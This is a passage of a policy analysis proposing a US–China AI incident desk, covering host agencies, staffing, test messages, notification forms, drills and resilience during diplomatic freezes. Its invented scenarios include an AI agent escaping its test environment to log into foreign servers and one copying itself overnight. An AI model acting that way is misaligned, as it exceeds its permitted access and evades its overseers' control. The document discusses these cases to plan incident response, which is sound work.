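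Tiers show how urgent a message is. Without them, every message looks like an emergency to the recipient, so senders hesitate to write. A night officer can leave a message marked "tier one", the lowest tier, until morning. A cautious sender may choose the lowest tier for a serious incident, so the receiving side should be able to raise the tier without asking.

### Which agencies should host the contacts

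Karson and Koh's main option has the State Department lead with CAISI's support, and pairs China's Foreign Ministry with the CAC. They also consider having the CAC lead the Chinese side. None of the four bodies passes all three tests alone.

| Candidate | Reachable at any hour | Authoritative | Technically fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Has a model in its nuclear centre, but no AI desk yet | Can send and receive messages for the government | No |
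| CAISI | No public duty system | Can only recommend | Yes |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Slow in past crises | Can speak abroad, but cannot direct other agencies | No |
| CAC | Untested with Washington | Strong over AI services at home, needs a mandate for foreign messages | Partly, through technical bodies that work with it |

CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models would also make it an awkward sole host. CAISI knows the subject, but according to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have had little serious contact with China's AI safety specialists. Regular working group meetings could change that in a year or two.

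The choice is closer on the Chinese side. The Foreign Ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart, and Sun Xiaobo, its coordinator for AI, has already co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. But the ministry lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the agencies that handle AI, and it depends on outside experts. If a warning reaches the ministry first, a diplomat must persuade another agency to read it.

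The CAC could shorten that path. It works with China's computer emergency team, and the Party commission above it includes Cai Qi, probably Xi's closest confidant, so an alarming assessment is likely to move up quickly. But the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, and its AI rules grew out of the control of online content. Karson and Koh want the CAC to take part as a state body, not as a Party organ. Even so, American officials may find it odd to report an accident at a laboratory to an agency that censors online content.

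For urgent warnings, the CAC's shorter path seems worth the awkwardness, provided that the Foreign Ministry gets a copy at the same time and sends any formal reply. The ministry could lead the working group's meetings, where a day's delay does no harm. This arrangement depends on Beijing allowing CAC officers to deal with Americans directly, which outsiders can't count on.

### One desk for a diplomat and a specialist

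The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the two offices through which Washington and Moscow exchange messages about nuclear arms, offer a way to combine expertise with authority. The director of the American centre is a State Department official, and the deputy is a senior active-duty military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. Karson and Koh suggest an AI Risk Reduction Center with the same structure, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

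The arrangement matters most in the first minutes of an incident. In the earlier example of the agent left to copy itself overnight, a specialist at the same desk could have told the duty officer what was urgent. If the two work in separate buildings, one has to find the other and explain the situation.

Staffing a shared desk with both a diplomat and a specialist around the clock would take at least ten people, twice as many as a single post. Keeping the diplomat on duty and the specialist on call would take fewer people but bring back some of the delay. CAISI, with its small budget, could hardly spare five people for nights when nothing happens. Existing nuclear watch staff might fill the diplomatic role if their managers allow it.

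Each government knows which missiles it owns, but an AI message may concern a program that no official has heard of, made by a company in another state. The specialist will often have to phone the developer to understand the question, so the AI deputy needs the big laboratories' after-hours phone numbers as well as technical knowledge. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, so it has the right companies to ask.

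### The cyber group that stopped in 2014

The United States and China have already tried a working group on a related subject, cybersecurity. Freeman and McFarland recount that China suspended its participation over the American indictments of May 2014. Although the dispute was about hacking, a subject the group covered, the group was the first thing to be suspended.

Its failure is the best evidence against relying on an AI group, since AI emergencies are likely to involve break-ins too. Keeping blame off the agenda, as Karson and Koh propose, would probably not have saved the earlier group, because the accusation came from American prosecutors, who did not need to raise it there. Any American indictment over a stolen model or an AI-assisted attack could have the same effect on the new group, whatever its members had promised each other.

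Washington is unlikely to delay a prosecution to protect a working group, and probably should not, but it could limit the damage. If the mandate states that the incident desk stays open when meetings are suspended, Beijing would have to decide separately to close the desk, and justify no longer hearing about an agent in its hospitals. Beijing could ignore such a clause, but the military agreements of the same year suggest that it can punish Washington in one place and keep talking in another.

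Contacts on cyber matters later resumed. In 2015 the two presidents agreed not to support the theft of commercial secrets by computer, an agreement Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. In 2016 the governments set up a hotline on cybercrime. A two-year gap would make an incident desk useless, but the working group's meetings could perhaps survive one if the members were still in their posts afterwards.

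### When an incident looks deliberate

A working group limited to technical matters may go unused when it is most needed. An AI agent moving through a power company's network at night with valid passwords looks like espionage. Officials who believe the channel is only for accidents will want proof of an accident before they use it, and that proof may take weeks. Meanwhile, the intelligence services take over, and they are reluctant to tell a rival state they suspect what they have seen.

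Karson and Koh reply that clearly hostile attacks by states belong in other channels. This exclusion is narrow, because the channel still covers intrusions that nobody has traced to a state.

The reply that clearly hostile cases belong in other channels has two weaknesses. First, each government would decide in private when a case had become "clearly" hostile. If Washington then stopped writing, Beijing could not tell whether the Americans knew nothing, suspected China, or were preparing to retaliate. Second, the most dangerous cases would go to the presidential hotline, the defence line and the embassies, which are the least reliable channels. Calls to them have gone unanswered for hours or days.

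The mandate can deal with the first weakness by keeping every incident on the technical channel until one government writes, in a sentence approved beforehand, that it is raising the matter elsewhere. Even then, the specialists would keep exchanging the facts needed to stop the damage, such as the addresses the agent was using and the keys to cancel, because these help the hospital regardless of who sent the agent. The leaders could argue about responsibility in the meantime.

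If the other government did launch the attack, asking about it would reveal that the victim has noticed. The attacker could then lie and use the time to entrench itself. Silence is probably the better choice for a quiet intrusion into a defence ministry, but not for an attack that is disabling a hospital's machines, because the attacker can already see that the hospital has noticed. Officials would need to judge which kind of case they had, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

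Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He also expects it would need its own technical staff. Both points favour a small group of named people over a general mailbox, since such a group can learn how the other side handles confidential information. Its members' mandate has to permit them, before any incident, to keep talking to a suspected attacker, because hardly any official will call one on their own authority.

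## Test messages, templates and drills

Even a working group with a good mandate needs upkeep, because members change jobs, ministries change their email systems, and an officer who has never opened an AI warning may not see which line matters. Governments' experience maintaining contact lists for cyberattacks and nuclear accidents gives some idea of what an AI list would need.

### The directory

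The United Nations runs the largest such list for cyberattacks, the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory. States agreed to create it in August 2022 and opened it in May 2024 with 92 members (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). By October 2025, more than 120 of the UN's 193 member states had joined (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025).

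A state can register diplomatic and technical contacts. In an AI emergency, the diplomatic contact would be authorized to accept a message for the government, and the technical contact would be able to judge what it means. Each entry should give an office, a phone number that someone answers at night, a deputy and the date of the last successful test.

Neither entry leads to the developer, who is often the only one able to switch an agent off. During the UN talks, some states proposed separate contacts for private companies, but others, including China and the United States, were wary. An AI directory would probably meet the same resistance, and each government would then have to call its own developers.

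Having too many contact lists is also a danger. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* transcribes a July 2026 debate in which Vanuatu's delegate said that the same few officials often have to run the UN directory, a separate cybercrime network, links between computer emergency teams and regional arrangements. Washington and Beijing have more staff, but an official there could be just as unsure where to report an AI agent in a hospital. The directory should therefore include a list of the incidents it covers and a note that senders who are unsure should use it anyway.

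### Test messages

Twice a year, without announcing the date, the UN's disarmament office emails every contact in the directory and asks for a reply within 48 hours. (Dominioni gives a 24-hour deadline for the first test, in June 2024.) In the December 2024 test, 179 of the 281 contacts replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply, according to an official's report to member states transcribed in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). These figures leave 13 contacts unexplained. Of the 112 states with contacts, 46 had every contact answer, another 46 had only some answer, and 20 had none answer.

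Sixty-four per cent of contacts met the deadline, which would be far too long for an AI emergency. The official apologized for testing so close to Christmas, though an emergency could easily happen then too.

The 20 silent states are more worrying than the overall rate. Counting the unexplained 13 as failures, 28 per cent of contacts did not reply. If every state had registered two contacts, and each had failed independently of the other, the expected number of silent states would be

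112 × 0.28² ≈ 9

The average state had 2.5 contacts, so complete silence from a state should be even rarer. States with only one contact explain part of the gap, but contacts in the same country also seem to fail together. A ministry's spam filter could cause this, and the UN official asked states to save the test address to keep messages out of junk mail. An AI desk should therefore put its diplomatic and technical contacts on separate email and telephone systems.

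When a contact does not answer, the UN writes to the state's mission in New York. It publishes only totals, to avoid embarrassing anyone, so other states cannot tell whose contacts work. A channel between two countries does not have this problem, because each desk sees whether the other replies.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, has tested its network of cyber contacts since 2016, according to an OSCE timeline. The network is based on one of 16 voluntary measures that all members have promised to follow, as the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* explains. A later project aimed to make the tests more frequent and broader, according to Cybil Portal's *Strengthening the work of the CBM 8 PoC crisis communication network*. However, interface's *Cyber confidence building measures* notes that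 there is little research on how states carry out such measures. The OSCE's experience is therefore better evidence that rivals will agree to tests than that their contacts answer quickly.

Two AI desks could test much more often, since each has only one counterpart. If a telephone number stops working at a random moment, the fault goes unnoticed for an average of three months with six-monthly tests, but only three and a half days with weekly ones. Frequent tests also give a better estimate of reliability. After two successful tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 52, it is probably below 6 per cent, at least in ordinary weeks.

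The weekly test message should arrive at a random hour and ask for a reply within ten minutes. It should also contain a question, such as the name of the specialist on call, so that the sender can tell a person's reply from an automatic receipt. Once a month, the duty officer should wake that specialist.

### A form for the first notice

With a fixed form, a tired official does not have to write a warning from scratch. The UN shared an example form with its contacts in March 2025, but states have not agreed on a standard version, and there was little support for making one compulsory. According to Digital Watch, some of the fields states suggested, such as roles and preferred channels, describe the sender more than the incident. In the July 2026 debate, Côte d'Ivoire asked for a form that is easy to use in an emergency and does not slow the exchange down.

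For AI, Karson and Koh suggest drawing on existing ways of classifying incidents, including the common reporting framework published in 2025 by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its 29 criteria cover what happened, when and where, who suffered harm, and what the AI system was doing. The framework is mainly meant to let governments compare incidents afterwards, so a first notice needs only some of the criteria. The notice also needs information that matters only during an emergency, such as what the recipient should do now. Because China does not belong to the OECD, the two sides should also take terms from China's own risk framework.

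The form below applies this to an invented case. An American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent leaves its test environment and logs in to two servers in southern China. The company's alarm goes off about an hour later. Times are in UTC, eight hours behind Beijing.

| Field | Entry | What Washington would leave out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | US-04, first notice, tier three (most urgent), sent 03:40 | Nothing |
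| Confirmed | An AI agent left its test environment at 01:15 and logged in to two servers in Guangdong at 01:50 | How it got out, because others could copy the method |
| Suspected | It may have left programs running on both servers | Theories about its aims, which could prove wrong |
| Location | The addresses of both servers | How the company traced them, which could reveal its monitoring |
| Operator | A US company, available through this desk at any hour | The company's name until it agrees, for fear of lawsuits and publicity |
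| System | A general-purpose model with hacking tools, able to find and use passwords | Test scores and weaknesses, because the model is unreleased |
| How to recognize it | Names of the files it creates and the addresses it contacts | Anything learned from spying |
| Known harm | None known, but we cannot see inside the servers | Nothing |
| Action taken | The company shut off the model at 03:20 and cancelled its access keys | Nothing |
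| Action requested | Disconnect both servers, keep their records and change any password used on them since 01:50 | Nothing |
| Cause and fault | Under investigation | Any admission or denial of fault, because the facts are incomplete |
| Next message | By 05:40, from a named specialist at a given number | Nothing |

Shutting off the model stops the agent from making new decisions, but an ordinary program the agent wrote can keep running. The notice therefore includes a request to disconnect the servers even though the agent has stopped.

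Leaving out the company's name does the most damage, because Chinese officials may suspect that an unnamed company is an intelligence agency. Developers could agree beforehand that the desk may name them to the other government, in confidence, when their system enters a foreign network. Leaving out the method of escape is also a problem. If the agent got out through a flaw in widely used software, the Chinese servers may have the same flaw, and withholding the method would leave them exposed. The desk should describe the flaw if the agent may still be using it.

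A Chinese sender might leave out more, particularly if every fact needed clearance. The two sides could therefore agree to include at least four fields: location, how to recognize the system, action requested and next message. A recipient can act on those without knowing whose agent the system is.

With agreed translations of the fixed phrases, staff would only have to fill in names, times and addresses at night. The translations would also prevent mismatches like those between the two versions of the London statement. The form should say that sending it is not an admission of breaking any law. The Frontier Model Forum warns that organizations will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report.

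### Exercises on an invented incident

A test message shows that somebody is there, but not whether that person can handle an emergency. In March 2025 the UN held its first simulation for directory contacts. Each state could send two people, who played a diplomatic or a technical contact and exchanged messages about an invented cyber incident. The three-hour simulation took place online, in English. States that had not joined the directory could also take part.

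To suit different time zones, the organizers ran two sessions for the Americas, Europe and Africa and two for Asia and the Pacific. Under this schedule, American and Chinese officials would not have practised with each other. A real emergency between the two countries would cross those time zones and usually fall at night for one side, so rehearsals should do the same.

Nuclear accident exercises are much larger. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organizations took part over 36 hours, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes* (2025). Exercises on this scale take place every three to five years. The IAEA also holds smaller ones, bringing the total to at least ten a year, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator. In one of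 the smaller exercises, 30 countries activated their emergency centres and eight sent field teams to Romania.

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the 1986 convention under which states warn each other of nuclear accidents. In 2025 an American team went to the site of a simulated accident. VATESI lists seven countries that sent teams, and Russia and China are not among them, though either may have taken part from home. The example is only a partial guide for AI. A country can measure radiation from a neighbour's accident without the neighbour's help, but a hospital that finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its network may be unable to tell where it came from.

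It is unclear whether Americans and Chinese have rehearsed an AI emergency together, because unofficial dialogues tend to publish statements rather than records of their working sessions. Xiao Qian has proposed both joint and parallel exercises, and the parallel kind would be easier to start. Each country would run the same invented case with its own desk, specialists and developers, then share a few results with the other side, such as how long the desk took to find someone who understood the notice.

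A joint version could use the form above. The American desk would send it at a time the Chinese desk did not know in advance. Observers on both sides would record when a person confirmed receipt, when a specialist read the notice, when that specialist asked a question, and when someone ordered the servers disconnected. The organizers would also put a mistake in the notice, such as a wrong address, to see whether the recipient queried it. In the next exercise the Chinese desk would send the warning, so that each side practised the embarrassing role.

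Exercises reveal information that a rival could use. If it learns how slowly the other side's night desk works, it could time a real attack for those hours. Using an invented company and network, and sharing response times only as ranges, would limit this risk. Each government could also run its first exercises alone and invite the other once it had fixed the worst faults.

Finding faults is useful only if someone fixes them. After the Cernavodă exercise, the participating organizations began analysing the results to find gaps, according to the NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency. An AI desk should assign each fault to a named person and set a date for a new test. If a specialist took 50 minutes to answer because the roster listed an old telephone number, the desk should call the new number that week and check the roster for other old numbers. The working group can discuss whatever needs both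 governments' agreement, such as changing an ambiguous word in the form.

### When relations freeze

The main objection to such practice is that rivals take part willingly in quiet months and then stop answering when they quarrel. Chinese staff on the military line answered American test calls but not serious ones. Beijing and Taipei opened a high-level hotline in 2015. Beijing suspended it the next year after a less friendly president took office in Taiwan, as Tong Zhao told Mishra, even though there had been no accident or clash.

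American and Russian cyber talks have a similar history. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, counts the consultations that began in June 2021 as the third attempt in a decade. They ended in February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When they were announced, President Vladimir Putin claimed that Russia had answered every American request about cyber incidents while Washington had ignored Russia's. Outsiders cannot check this claim. If both desks kept a log of messages and replies, the two governments would at least have the same record when they disagreed.

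Other routines continued through the war. Six months after the invasion, states agreed to create the UN directory, with Russian and Western support. Russia later urged states to use it in good faith and not leave it unused, according to Tyazhlova's *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation*. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAIIS, reports that in July 2026 Russia was still asking for improvements and proposed UN cyber exercises for developing countries. Cuba has named contacts for the directory, and Israel says it took part in the test messages. The OSCE's network also kept meeting, and the OSCE reports that 86 contacts from 51 of the 57 states attended its fourth annual meeting, held after the invasion.

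Meetings and membership take little effort, though, and do not prove that anyone would use the contacts in a crisis. Argentina's delegate said in July 2026 that the directory's success depends not only on periodic tests but also on states becoming confident enough to use it. Established relationships did bring Tonga rapid help from partners after an attack on its health system in 2025. But Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in blaming the attackers, so this was cooperation among friendly states.

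The strongest evidence against the objection comes from nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals. Its foreign ministry said it would still notify Washington of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and the United States later said it would do the same. These notices are short, follow a set form and require no conversation. Each side also needs them, because a test launch could look like an attack.

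An AI notice could share most of those features, but Washington and Beijing lack the habit that the Soviets and Americans built up over decades. The objection is therefore probably right about meetings and joint exercises, which a government can cancel to show displeasure. It is weaker against a short message between duty officers, as long as both governments still want to receive it. Drills cannot keep a channel open if a leader orders the desk to stop replying.

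Exercises can also prepare staff for that order. Halfway through one, the organizers could tell the receiving desk that its minister has forbidden all contact, then check whether the warning still reaches the hospital. Above all, staff need to learn to pass the warning on, even if they are not allowed to reply.

Weekly tests would also reveal a freeze early. If the other desk had answered for a year and then missed two tests during a quarrel over Taiwan, the silence would be hard to blame on a technical fault. American officials would then know in advance that, in an AI emergency, they should warn the embassy, the foreign ministry and China's computer emergency team at the same time, without waiting for the desk to reply.

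## Comparing the formats and combining them

None of the five formats passes all three tests alone. The table shows each format's grades for a fast emergency, such as an AI agent already inside a hospital's network. (J) marks a grade based on judgement, usually because nobody has tried the contact or because the two countries do not yet have such a format. The other grades follow from published facts.

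| Format | Reachable | Authoritative | Technically fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | No. Sessions are months apart, and nobody has tried the direct contacts in an emergency | Yes. The chairs speak for their governments and have access to their presidents | No. Neither chair has tested models, and reports of the talks name no specialists |
| Evaluator exchange | No. Neither side has published a night roster (J) | No. CAISI can only recommend, and China's best-known testers are outside the government | Yes. Testing models is their job |
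| Laboratory dialogue | No. Participants have one another's numbers but no duty to answer (J) | No. They speak for themselves | Yes, though few work for the company that would hold the logs (J) |
| Academic collaboration | No, for the same reason (J) | No. They speak for themselves | Yes on the science, less so on one company's system (J) |
| Standing working group | No. The military maritime group has no duty officer, and an AI group would need a separate desk (J) | Yes, if its mandate lets members acknowledge warnings (J) | Yes, if governments appoint engineers (J) |

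The working group comes closest, but every entry in its row is a forecast, and both of its passes depend on what the governments write into the mandate.

All five formats fail the test of reachability because none includes paid staff on duty at night, and more frequent or friendlier meetings would not change that. Their grades would improve in a slower emergency, such as a suspected theft of model weights that investigators are still confirming.

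### What each format costs and risks

| Format | Main cost | Worst risk | Cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | Senior officials' time | A demand for concessions | Keeping chips and tariffs off the agenda |
| Evaluator exchange | Staff time, which CAISI is short of | Leaks of test methods and thresholds | A written list of what to share |
| Laboratory dialogue | Travel and an independent organizer | Leaks of know-how | Keeping to general concepts |
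| Academic collaboration | Very little for governments | Accusations against individual scholars | Publishing the results |
| Standing working group | Salaries, for at least ten people if it runs a shared desk | Suspension in a quarrel | A desk that stays open when meetings stop |

*Topics for Track IIs*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, describes two kinds of leak that can happen at unofficial talks. Proliferation means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use abilities, which a researcher might do by explaining a clever training method. Unintended disclosure means letting the other side learn what one's own systems can do. An evaluator could do this without describing any method, for example by complaining that a hacking test has become too easy.

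The think tank IAPS recommends subjects that improve safety without adding much to a model's abilities. It lists ways to keep AI systems safe when they interact, to prevent them from seeking too much influence, and to detect hazardous behaviour. Detection would be the most useful in an emergency, because a Chinese hospital and an American laboratory both need to recognize a misbehaving agent.

Evaluators could reveal more secrets than other participants. An American executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for testing how well advanced models can hack. Asia Society explains that publishing the test thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. An American who knew the thresholds would have to weigh every sentence in a meeting with Chinese evaluators, so CAISI would do better to send people who don't know them. Singer would also exclude from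 the talks the specialized biological knowledge that developers feed into their models.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn in *International AI safety dialogues* that an institution worried about leaks to rivals may forbid its staff to attend, even if nothing has leaked. They also describe people who heard that AI could cause a catastrophe and responded by wanting their own group to build it faster. This comes from their own and their acquaintances' experience, not from a study, but it is a reason to keep military uses off the agenda of an unofficial meeting.

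Some American politicians worry more about spying. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the May 2026 summit that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. That is a reasonable fear about laboratory visits but a weaker objection to an incident desk, whose messages consist of server addresses, file names and requests to change passwords. The desk's roster is a greater danger, since a list of specialists and their home telephone numbers would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach.

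Suspicion alone can do damage. The head of the chip company Nvidia left his post in November 2026 after reports linked him to a suspected Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The newspaper had reported earlier that month that China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets were at risk. A junior evaluator under similar suspicion could lose a security clearance long before anyone established the facts.

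Participants in unofficial talks face a related accusation of conducting foreign policy without permission. Guest and colleagues cite the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons. Some critics thought the conferences had become tainted, and several people associated with them lost influence. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to invite both hawks and doves and to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves. In Washington, officials also have to consider Congress. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center expects possible hearings and investigations after the November midterm elections, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

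A demand for concessions is most likely in the official dialogue, where the same two men also negotiate tariffs. In an evaluator exchange, the Chinese side might demand access to American models. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system without access to it, and Asia Society notes that Americans can easily hear this as a request for sensitive technology.

The demand may also come after the talks have begun. Karson and Koh want the notification channel to have renewal provisions, and each renewal would be a chance to ask for something. A channel that continues automatically unless one government objects in writing would offer fewer chances.

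### Kimmel's poll

The choice of format depends partly on which subjects the two governments can discuss. Kimmel polled seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks, who rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. He took the topics from the Oxford Martin Initiative's list and from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

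The former officials had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the officials doubted that it would work on most topics. The other group was more hopeful and thought the topics were more urgent.

Biosecurity controls on models and renewed talks on nuclear risk joined weapons misuse and non-state actors at the top of the combined ranking. Repairing open-source software was not among these four, although the former officials thought it feasible. Kimmel says such repairs require close cooperation and that a statement of principles might help.

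The groups probably differ because they have experienced different kinds of meetings. The former officials watched governments bargain and saw many talks collapse, while the others mostly met people who had volunteered to discuss AI risk. Neither experience is a neutral guide to a dialogue led by two finance officials.

The group of former officials is also too small to rank the topics precisely. If one of them changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would move by almost 0.3. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, the 95 per cent margin of error on an average of seven ratings is about 0.9 in either direction, enough to reorder many of the topics. All the former officials were American contacts of Kimmel's, so their answers are weak evidence of what Beijing considers feasible.

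Respondents rated topics rather than formats, so we can't tell from the poll whether a working group would do better than a dialogue. Three of the four leading topics are technical, which suits evaluators and other specialists. They also include biological and chemical weapons, where a careless explanation could do the most harm, so exchanges on these topics would need the strictest rules about what to share.

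### The stalling objection

Some American critics go further than the pessimists in Kimmel's poll and argue that Beijing benefits from unproductive talks. As Kimmel summarizes their view, Chinese negotiators have little reason to give anything up, and long negotiations preserve the status quo, which in some areas is what Beijing wants. American officials might also put off measures that could upset the talks.

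These critics point to Beijing's record. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has kept its existing commitments poorly. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Chinese officials and companies call chip controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants to keep those controls tight, thinks Beijing sees the American wish to talk as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

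The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes a milder version of the argument, accepting talks but opposing signing anything. Naval treaties could limit tonnage because inspectors could measure ships, but AI has no equivalent. R Street also thinks the Treasury should have no part in setting technical norms for AI safety, and fears that finance officials will negotiate commitments nobody can properly verify.

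These are good reasons to avoid promises of restraint, but they matter much less for an incident desk. A government gains by stalling when the other side is holding something back until the talks finish. A desk requires neither government to hold anything back, and Washington has not waited for the dialogue. The US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks and expects no agreement on censorship, but that still leaves many risks that affect both countries. VOA reported that even McGuire told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand AI's risks and build some confidence.

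Beijing could still stall over the desk, since the channel was not yet working in mid-November. Outsiders cannot tell which government caused the delay, or whether either did, and Asia Society expects the wider process to take at least a year or two. A deadline would help, because if both governments promised to exchange a working telephone number by a certain date and one failed to, critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

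### The containment objection

Many people in Beijing have the opposite worry, that Americans use safety to keep China behind. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media article claiming that Washington has confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Some proposals could be read that way. Under one that he cites, called Plan A, both countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, and a pause would keep the leading country ahead. Kimmel thinks that Beijing may see such a deal as covert containment, and notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind.

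American statements add to the suspicion. Lim and Kok report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in a September 2026 essay, where he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". According to Asia Society, American laboratories work so closely with security agencies that they look like part of the national-security state. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that pressing China to restrict its open models would look like a backdoor attempt to hold back its companies.

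Defenders of cooperation answer that neither country has to give up the race. In *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), Kyle Chan argues that the two can "compete vigorously" while reducing shared risks, and that they do not need broad trust to do so. Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute told Zhu, "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection." Both men work for American organizations, but Zhu's article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, so the argument is at least acceptable in Beijing. Some Chinese scholars have also asked for talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

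Their answer is convincing for a notification desk, because the same form and deadlines apply to an accident in either country. It is less convincing for an evaluator exchange, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. A Chinese evaluator who described a domestic model's strengths could reasonably fear that the information would influence the next chip rule. The department could promise to keep evaluation separate from export controls, but Beijing would have no way to check.

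### Why a second route helps

A desk without promises of restraint can survive both objections, but a government can still close it in a quarrel. A second route for warnings reduces that danger, though how much depends on who can close the second route. The following numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier example of a single chain.

Suppose that a warning depends on five steps. Four of them work nine times in ten. The fifth, political approval, works only one time in two because the governments are quarrelling. The chance that one route succeeds is

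0.9⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

or 33 per cent. Now add a second route with its own versions of the four reliable steps, but make both routes depend on the same approval. The four steps all work about 66 per cent of the time on each route, so the chance that at least one warning arrives is

0.5 × (1 − 0.34²) ≈ 0.44

or 44 per cent. If the second route has a separate approval, the chance is

1 − 0.67² ≈ 0.55

or 55 per cent.

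The two arrangements would perform almost equally well in quiet months. If approval also worked nine times in ten, at least one of the two routes would succeed 79 per cent of the time with a shared approval and 83 per cent with separate ones. Successful tests in those months would therefore do little to show that a single order could stop both routes.

The calculation overstates the benefit of a second route, because both warnings usually start in the same laboratory. If both routes need the same staff to notice the problem, judge it serious and decide to speak, almost all the benefit of a second route comes from having a separate approval. In a quarrel, adding a second route raises the chance from 33 to 36 per cent if it needs the same approval as the first, and to 51 per cent if its approval is separate.

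Approvals are rarely independent either, especially in China, where one instruction can reach both ministries and universities. Suppose each route is approved half the time overall, but when the official route is refused, the other is also refused three times out of four. The chance then falls from 51 to 43 per cent, which is still better than having two routes that one official can close.

Two messages about the same event can also cause confusion. If a ministry and a professor each pass on a warning about an agent in Guangdong, the recipients may think there are two agents. Both messages should carry the same reference number.

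### Two designs compared

The simpler design is an official desk supported by evaluators and outside experts. Each government staffs a desk at all hours and lets its officers acknowledge warnings without asking permission. Evaluators take turns on call to explain what a message means, and outside experts on a standing list advise their own government. Each side can then reach an official contact at any time who has authority to respond and access to technical expertise.

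The fuller design adds an unofficial route for use during a freeze. Suppose the Chinese desk has not acknowledged an urgent American message within half an hour. The American desk then gives a short text to a scientist in the United States who knows colleagues in Beijing. The text contains only the agent's location, how to recognize it, the action requested and the time of the next message. The scientist sends the text to two of those colleagues, who pass it to China's computer emergency team. Nobody discusses blame or negotiates, and the scientists do not have to get a reply.

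| Situation | Desk, evaluators and experts | The same with an unofficial route |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | Works well | Little improvement |
| Beijing closes the desk in a quarrel | Warning probably fails | Warning may arrive, without an official reply |
| Beijing forbids all contact with Americans | Warning probably fails | Warning probably fails too |
| Main cost | Night staff | Night staff, and risk to the scientists |

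Unofficial talks have outlasted official ones before. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks continued after the Geneva channel lapsed, and led in 2026 to a Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press. A participant in other such exchanges recalls in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that think tanks, experts and companies stayed in fairly active contact while the official dialogue stalled. The participant was struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety". That difference is a reason to keep the scientists' text short and factual.

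However, the talks lapsed in that period because the American administration had lost interest, and neither government had told scientists to stay away from one another. During a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese participants might receive that instruction. Guest and colleagues expect them to have closer government connections on average than Americans do, so their approval is less separate than it looks. Those connections could also help a warning reach the right office quickly.

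A scientist who carries messages for Washington could also lose the trust of colleagues, just as a scientist on the expert list could, so only a few people should carry messages, and only in emergencies.

### Where a low-trust pair could start

Washington and Beijing could start with the simpler design, because most of the work is domestic. Each government can staff its desk, choose its evaluators and draw up its list of experts without asking the other. The two sides need to agree only on a telephone number, a short form and a weekly test. This would satisfy R Street's condition that Washington sign nothing, and Chinese critics would have little reason to call it containment, since neither country promises to slow down.

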